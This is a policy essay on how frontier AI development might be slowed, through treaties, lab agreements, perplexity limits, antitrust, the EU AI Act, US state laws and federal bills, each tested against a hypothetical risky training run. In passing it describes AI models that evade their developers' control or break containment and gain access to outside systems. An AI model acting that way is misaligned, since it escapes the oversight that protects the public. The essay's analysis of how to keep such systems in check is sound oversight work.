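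*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, and that people might not get a second attempt at controlling one. It also argues that such a machine would be as deadly from a data centre in Iceland as from one next door, and so has to be handled by treaty. A city can deal with cigarette smoke because the smoke harms people nearby.

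Yudkowsky then considers what would happen if one participant stopped. If Hassabis had tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would have fired and replaced him. If Google's founders had ended its AI research, the researchers would have gone to other companies. Bankrupting one lab would let the others buy the chips it had been using, because Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sells everything it produces. AI researchers excuse their work by saying that someone else would take their place, and Yudkowsky agrees that this is true, whether or not it excuses them.

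Most campaigners can hope for results in proportion to their efforts. Preventing one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different. He writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths.

He proposes an international treaty to halt further increases in the capabilities of general AI. Governments would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. He wrote the essay after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he spends much of it explaining why such attacks are wrong and wouldn't work. He says a law also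 rests on force, but people can predict that force and avoid it by obeying.

The argument makes a convincing case that one lab could not end the race by dropping out. It doesn't yet show that only law can end it, because in each of his examples one participant stops while the rest carry on. If all the leading labs agreed to stop together, a researcher who wanted to keep going would have no leading lab to move to. Others could still buy the chips, but a new company would need time to catch up. A private agreement could therefore plausibly pause the race for some months, perhaps longer, but probably not permanently.

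The value of a few months' delay depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a partial slowdown saves lives on average, and a careful insider can contribute to it. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, a short delay only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky's conclusion that only law can work therefore depends on his pessimism about alignment as well as his account of competition.

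Scientists have also restrained themselves voluntarily. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists broadly complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. So a profession can stop for a few months without a law. But the biologists had far less money at stake than the labs do, and even they soon had a government agency behind their rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made its own guidelines a condition of its grants.

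Even if only law could work, a law might still fail. But Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to slow the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, and without the world dictatorship some people had thought necessary. One commenter on his essay objected that states can also be capricious. The June order that froze Anthropic's models without established rules is an example of what the commenter had in mind. Yudkowsky isn't asking for that kind of force, because it gives labs no rules they can follow to avoid a penalty.

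### Could fewer than ten people slow it down?

Geoffrey Irving urged safety researchers to consider government posts, and has since left the UK's AI Security Institute to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. He makes the problem sound smaller. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that you could probably list fewer than ten people in the world whose agreement would be enough to slow AI development, not an "enormous, impersonal sea of people".

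This is a reason to doubt that a race is inevitable. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* also suggests that having few competitors helps. Ten people can meet, learn what the others fear, and notice if one stops coming. If each is already frightened, they are in something like the stag hunt, where reassurance that the others will cooperate can be enough for each to do the same.

But Irving's list includes the leaders of a couple of countries, and possibly people in China, as well as the heads of the labs. He doesn't claim that the lab heads could manage it without governments. He also said that none of them wanted to hear the argument for slowing down, and that "they only want to do the non-unilateral things". A sensible lab in the race game would want the same, since it gains nothing by holding back alone. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay, which came after he spoke, are partial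 exceptions, though both companies intended to carry on afterwards.

The people on the list can also change. Hassabis would surely have been on it in June, but by August he no longer ran Google DeepMind. OpenAI's staff and investors reversed its board's decision in five days in 2023, and Anthropic's leaders now answer to public shareholders as well. An agreement among ten people lasts only as long as they keep their jobs and their organisations go along with it. They would need to make it bind their successors too, usually through a law or a treaty.

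Irving wants governments to do more. Any government acting alone can prepare defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments could also impose a pause of a few months shortly before a lab trains a particularly dangerous model, so that staff could move to safety work and perhaps use safer methods that are two to ten times slower. The most ambitious step would be a treaty among several countries for a longer slowdown. He thinks the best time for governments to slow AI down has probably passed, and that they should do so now.

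He is fairly unconcerned about the economic cost, because businesses have barely begun learning to use the models they already have. He thinks people could keep getting more out of those models for ten years. If so, mutual restraint is worth more than its payoff of 3 in the game, and an agreement would be easier to keep. This is a better argument for a joint slowdown than for a lone one, because a lab selling last year's model next to a competitor's new one would still lose customers, even if they could get much more out of the old model.

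### The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). In November OpenAI's leaders suggested more specific limits but said less about who would enforce them.

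Pachocki published the first of these on 22 November. He proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and commit not to cross it until people had got better at understanding and monitoring AI. Developers could move to the next limit once they had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a small unit of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms.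 He says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

Perplexity is attractive because it could show a model getting more powerful before anybody knows what the model can do. Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. But he acknowledged several weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Labs test on different data, and perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses gains made after pretraining, including those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near the floor a small improvement may mean a large gain in intelligence.

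Davidmanheim points out that labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90 (the sum of their logarithmic scores for every token). A lab that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 130 reports 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that didn't adjust for this would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that they weren't making a specific proposal. They are probably right about the adjustment, but a rival could reasonably be wary of a measure that favours the company proposing it.

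Cheating is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot this trick, but a lab could find subtler ones. To catch those, auditors would need to read the lab's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Sometimes it might not be clear what counted as cheating, for example if a lab started training its models to do something other than predict the next token.

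A limit on pretraining would also let labs keep discovering better methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or the agreement ended, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and the limit wouldn't prevent that training. They still favour the proposal, because a temporary delay is useful and a flawed standard can be improved. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap the computing power that labs use or make them wait before using new models. Compliance with either rule would be easier to check than whether a lab had disguised its model's abilities.

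On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) adds that Altman and Brockman don't think the labs alone should decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

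They too favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, but perplexity can't measure how far a model is ahead of a person. Redwood researchers found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next token, and nobody thought those models were superintelligent. The proposal's requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more useful because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, though somebody still has to judge whether the demonstration is good enough.

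Neither proposal names that person or body. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) finds that Altman and Brockman don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei, writing the same day, asked for legislation. Embedded evaluators could check whether companies follow the rules, but they couldn't punish violations.

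In race-game terms, a shared threshold makes cheating easier to see without increasing the penalty for it. That can be enough if the labs expect to keep dealing with each other or already share the same fear. Altman and Brockman seem to understand the rest of the problem. They say that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost", that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that shared standards would protect a careful company from losing out. OpenAI has made a start on transparency by deciding to publish its perplexity over time, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that telling rivals how fast you are improving may speed them up unless they have also agreed to a limit.

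### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

On 18 September, a week after Benton warned that joint restraint could bring antitrust liability, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now known. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that customers would get less for their money if the labs progressed more slowly than they would under competition.

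The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but the race game suggests this is a poor alternative, because each lab does worse by restraining itself alone. The plaintiffs' lawyer warns that AI could kill everyone, though he blames private agreements between self-interested companies.

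The case has an obvious weakness because American antitrust law requires plaintiffs to prove an agreement, and three executives who publicly praise an essay haven't necessarily made one. A signed promise not to train models beyond a certain perplexity would be much easier to challenge in court.

The companies would answer that they were protecting the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger lives. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable. A court might treat an agreement between AI companies differently, since the engineers' rule was about prices and courts often accept common safety standards. But the main argument for pacing AI is that competition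 makes the product dangerous, which is close to the argument the Court rejected in the engineers' case.

The waiver Amodei asked for in September would cover only certain conversations about safety, and the government wouldn't need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. They may have meant different activities, since a lab doesn't need a waiver to publish its perplexity or pause its own training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Trump administration rejected Amodei's idea.

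An antitrust waiver would let willing labs agree to a limit, but it wouldn't make an unwilling lab join or a dishonest one keep its word. A law that set the limit itself would deal with both problems, and labs wouldn't need an agreement with one another to follow it. They can also campaign for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI.

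## What existing and proposed laws could stop

A law that binds every lab helps only if somebody can use it in time. Suppose a lab in California plans to start in ten days a three-month pretraining run for its most powerful model yet. Its safety staff have written a memo warning that the model may learn to evade their control, and they estimate a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a year. The managers have read the memo and decided to go ahead. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and no customer will use the model for months.

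Any law can then be judged by who outside the company would find out, who could order a halt, how quickly and on what proof, and what the company would lose by disobeying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's AI Act, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This consensus concerns disclosure, which might bring the memo to an official's attention, but the official would still need some power to stop the run.

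### The European Union's power over its market

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that sells models in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a new model will exceed that threshold. Labs reserve computing power for big runs well in advance, so the Commission's AI Office could hear about this run before it began. The office would learn the model's size, but not that the safety staff objected to it.

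The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also make the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

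These powers work much better against a model already on sale than against a training run that hasn't started. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Commission can't test a model that doesn't exist. The Commission could warn the lab that it might keep the finished model out of Europe, which would make the run less profitable. But the lab could still train the model, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. The Commission also has no deadline for acting, and may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue.

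The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further in theory. Its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but in this case the managers have already judged them acceptable.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic summarised the main duties in a post endorsing the bill before it passed. Developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and confidentially give the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These duties would not reliably reveal the memo in time, because no incident has happened and the model is not yet in use.

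The whistleblower provision is more useful. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, so a member of the safety staff could take the memo to California's attorney general on the first day.

However, the attorney general could not use SB 53 to stop the run. The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the lab had promised never to train a model under these conditions, it would be breaking the law but could easily afford the fine. If it had promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, as Anthropic now does, it might not be breaking the law at all. Because a law of this kind holds companies only to the promises they choose to make, it gives them a reason to promise less.

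New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, creates an office to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not from training one. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

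Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An auditor might well discover that managers had overruled their safety staff. That could inform the next decision, but a three-month run could end before the auditor reported.

### Courts and export controls

Officials can also use powers that legislators created for other purposes. By mid-October 2026, eight states were suing OpenAI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, they wanted a court to bar OpenAI from further testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, and from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it could ensure that those models would be aligned with human values.

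An attorney general who had the memo could bring a similar case against the lab in the hypothetical. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, and a company that defies one is in contempt of court. But a judge would normally want the state to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The state would have to apply laws on, say, public nuisance to a danger that has not yet materialised. The memo would be its best evidence, and the lab would call other experts who disagreed with the memo.

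The federal government has acted faster. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, an export-control order against Anthropic cut off access to two models on 12 June. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Export controls are an awkward way to stop a training run in an American data centre, since nothing has to leave the country. They could still disrupt the run, because American rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, and many of the lab's engineers may be foreign.

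Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or clearance. Under it, officials might see the model in the hypothetical a month before its release, long after the training that worried the staff.

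### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which sets out four layers of control:

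1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone else.

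The accord covers training, which most of the disclosure laws barely address. If the lab had signed it, the memo ought to reach the internal team, the auditor and the board committee. But everyone with the authority to stop the run works for the company or sits on its board. OpenAI already had a committee that could block a release, and its chair would not say in 2025 whether it had ever asked for a delay. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves.

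The signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would be an improvement, because a company could no longer drop its auditor over inconvenient findings. But it still wouldn't give any public official the power to halt training, since none of the four layers includes one.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 would put technical experts from outside the companies in charge of testing. According to SiliconANGLE, he wants a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". According to Fortune (2026), the body would work with government agencies and laboratories on national security. It would also encourage labs to publish descriptions of their models, protect the models against theft and pay for safety research. Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have it running before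 the end of the year, which is more realistic for an organisation that begins with volunteers than for a new federal agency.

The proposed oversight body's tests would come too late to stop the hypothetical lab. Labs would share a model up to 30 days before release. By then, this lab would have finished the training its staff feared and could have been using the model internally for weeks. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) says the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, but a lab that disagreed could ignore the slowdown because the body would only coordinate it.

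The body would have more power once passing its tests became a condition of selling a model in the United States. Hassabis says this "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective. He is right that a test should be shown to work before it becomes compulsory, because bad tests could keep out safe models and let through dangerous ones. But compliance stays voluntary until somebody decides that the tests are good enough, and the labs that pay for the body have some reason to keep finding faults in them. Even a compulsory test would apply only to models that are sold, so a lab that mainly wanted a new model in order to build the next one could put off the test by delaying sales.

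### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals of 30 November deal with training directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describe five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
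2. Government agencies or licensed private testers test models, and the government can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.
5. Regulators can block training or deployment above certain levels of capability if safeguards have not kept up.

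Under these rules the lab would have to write a risk assessment before the run, and an embedded evaluator could compare it with the memo. The government could then forbid the run by showing that the model would cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. It would not have to prove that a catastrophe was coming. Regulators would have to predict the model's capabilities before it was trained, although they could also test unfinished versions during the three months and intervene partway through.

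How quickly the government could intervene would depend on details that Amodei has left to legislators. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says blocking would follow a "defined administrative process", which could take anywhere from a few hours to a year. HotAir is hostile to Amodei and suspects that the evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Its suggestion that Anthropic controls all these institutions is exaggerated, but a licensing authority should check evaluators for such ties before letting them audit a lab.

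The waiting period restricts how a lab uses a finished model. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Amodei would also let regulators extend the wait.

Anthropic, for example, finished training three models between July and October 2026. With a 90-day wait, a model finished in mid-July could not have helped with capabilities research until mid-October, when Anthropic had probably already finished two better ones. With the 14-day wait that the company is trying voluntarily, researchers could have started using the July model at the end of the month, probably before its successor was ready. The longer wait would therefore force the lab to build new models with help from much older ones. It would stop the run in the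 hypothetical only if the lab needed its newest model for that run.

Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go much further, banning AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. A ban would avoid the argument over whether a company's safeguards were good enough, but somebody would still have to decide before a training run started whether it would produce a banned model. The managers in the hypothetical would surely deny that it would.

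### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks before Amodei published these principles, *Politico* revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill with a much weaker power to stop a lab. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

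Labs would hire independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and could pay them directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to Commerce.

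By Wiblin's account, the department could stop the model only by taking a detailed case, personally signed off by the Commerce Secretary, to the federal district court in Washington, DC. The case would have to explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the department's expertise. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin as saying that the draft also tells the court to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer.

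An order would lapse after 45 days, and the department would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. To hold back the run in the hypothetical for a year, the department would have to prove its case nine times in a row.

The memo might not be enough to win even once. The draft defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", and Wiblin says it's unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. But a judge could reasonably find that a danger is not impending if it has a 90% chance of not happening within the year and would come from a model that nobody has begun to train.

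### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the same thresholds as the draft, 50 casualties and $1 billion, and the same definition of imminent risk as present or impending. Any concern that those terms would exclude the memo therefore applies to both bills.

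The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would make a lab stop before it could contest an order, whereas Anthropic's draft would let it continue until a judge ruled. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on a preliminary finding, and without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The lab could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge it in court.

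A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. One provisional order and four final orders would cover a year.

The FRONTIER Act would also make someone outside the company more likely to see the memo. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed evaluator who could access unredacted records at any time. The evaluator would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or about $900 million per violation over a three-month run. A company worth more than a trillion dollars might decide to pay that, but deliberate violations would also be a crime, and executives could go to prison.

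The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves unclear whether the bill covers models that have not yet been trained. It defines a frontier model as one "that was trained" with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and requires that somebody make the underlying foundation model available or use it in commerce. The lab's lawyers could argue that an untrained model meets neither condition. The government would answer that the bill covers companies that have "initiated the training" of such a model, so its drafters must have meant to include training in progress. Legislators could settle the matter by adding a few words about planned models.

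### The argument over the burden of proof

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly defended the draft that weekend, and Mowshowitz reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said the company wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency but also wanted to prevent abuse of such a substantial power. He compared the procedure with existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

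The fear of abuse is reasonable. The Trump administration excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work in February and froze its best models in June. Wiblin thinks officials who dislike the company would use any discretion to extract political concessions and do nothing about dangerous research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but also thought it might make sense to limit the powers that a hostile president could most easily misuse.

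But judges can restrain a hostile official without making the government prove so much before anything stops. Mowshowitz points out that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thinks the comparison with workplace safety understates the danger of AI, because people may be unable to reverse a loss of control. Wiblin suggests keeping the judge, who protects Anthropic from abuse, but letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that one reluctant or vindictive Commerce Secretary couldn't leave the whole country without a remedy.

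Bullock objects more sharply to the draft's treatment of evaluators, who would have to register but would not need a licence. He expects them to compete for business by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, and the government could revoke their licences if the models they approved proved too dangerous. Bullock preferred some of Anthropic's provisions on auditors' access to information, though. Cimino said the company was considering how to prevent labs from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

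Critics also asked why the draft had changed so little after the summer's accidents. Cimino says it would require labs to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he complains that, with such high thresholds, the attack on Hugging Face "would not trigger anything". A court could also halt a model's internal use, which Mowshowitz considers a big improvement on earlier rules. His complaint is fairer about court orders, because an attack that killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would justify one only if it showed that something far worse was imminent.

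Anthropic's position has moved back and forth. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would have let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei as wanting an agency that could block a release immediately. In the October draft, the agency had to persuade a judge that disaster was imminent. By the end of November, Amodei again wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risk, and also to block training. Cimino says the draft translated the June ideas into legal language and left out newer ones that the company was still working on. That explains why the draft had no waiting period, but not why it set a higher burden of proof.

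### Preemption

Much of the anger was about preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a good federal law would protect people in states that have none. The danger is that Congress replaces several working laws with a weaker one and prevents the states from improving on it.

The federal proposals of 2026 differ in which state laws they would preempt. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and later drew the FRONTIER Act from it. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft borrowed many safety provisions from the states but would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought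 its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, but would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue for penalties.

Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas, which cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. It also lists the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by statute, regulation or court decree. Wiblin noticed that this clause isn't connected to the bill's preemption provision, so as written the states would keep that power. If Anthropic connected the two, California could not stop the run in the hypothetical even if everyone in its government believed the memo. Lawsuits like the one against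 OpenAI might also become impossible.

Calvin and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the bill would make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model. Whether they are right depends largely on that unfinished clause, but also on how courts would read another provision, which bars any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Cimino says the bill wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers, but a company facing a repeat of the June order would surely cite that provision to fight it.

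In June, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, on some points such as internal use and reporting deadlines, weaker than existing state law. Cimino replied that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft preserved state laws on whistleblowers, children and liability. The revisions he promised concern evaluators and kill switches, but a government that can require a kill switch still needs the authority to order its use.

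In his November principles, Amodei says federal law should set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed the rules. If Anthropic rewrites its bill to match, California could create its own power to halt training. Until then, members of Congress have a draft from Anthropic that would override several of the stricter state laws Amodei's essay favours.

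### The hypothetical under each regime

The table applies each regime to the run due to start in ten days, as if Congress had passed the proposals unchanged.

| Regime | Who would know | Who could halt the run | How quickly | On what proof | Cost of disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office would know the model's size | Nobody, clearly; the Commission could keep the finished model out of the EU | No deadline | Serious and substantiated concern, to require risk reduction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
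| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Officials, if staff blow the whistle; Illinois auditors from 2028 | Nobody under these laws | No halt available | No halt available | For other breaches, up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York |
| State lawsuit | An attorney general, if staff blow the whistle | A judge | Days at best | Likely success and irreparable harm | Contempt of court |
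| Federal export controls | No one reliably | The federal government, indirectly | Overnight | No established standard for AI risk | Penalties under export law |
| White House Accord | The company, its auditor and its board | The company | Whenever it chooses | Its own judgement | Reputation only |
| Hassabis's standards body | Testers, up to 30 days before release | Nobody; it could coordinate a slowdown | After training | Failed tests | Loss of the US market, once the tests are compulsory |
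| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators and regulators | The government | Before or during the run, after an administrative process | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities ahead of safeguards | For legislators to decide |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Secretary's request | Once the judge rules; each order lasts 45 days | Imminent catastrophe that no milder measure would prevent | Contempt of court |
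| FRONTIER Act | A licensed evaluator, who has 72 hours to refer an imminent risk | The Commerce Secretary, if the bill covers untrained models | At once in an emergency; 45 days, then 90 | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prosecution if deliberate |

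## Whether national governments can be relied on

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model's development before any court had heard the case. That power would have no effect if the Secretary didn't want to use it, and it could do harm if the Secretary misread the evidence or used it for political revenge. It would also apply only to labs subject to American law.

### The president and the new Congress

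On 24 September, hours before he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also quotes him saying "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. But prosecutors normally act after somebody has broken a law, so they can't do much about a training run that is dangerous but legal.

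Trump sounded more flexible after he met Xi again in November. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as accepting "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors value Anthropic alone at more than a trillion dollars, so he might well reject a law that seriously delayed new models.

Most Americans seem to want firmer rules. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five people, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The first result matches a 2025 Gallup survey, which asked about AI safety and data security together, so some respondents may have been thinking of their privacy. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist Steven Koonin argues that American opposition to AI is mostly about its energy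 use and its role in areas such as hiring and policing, and hardly at all about whether the country should lead in developing it. The polls are therefore better evidence of support for regulation than for a pause.

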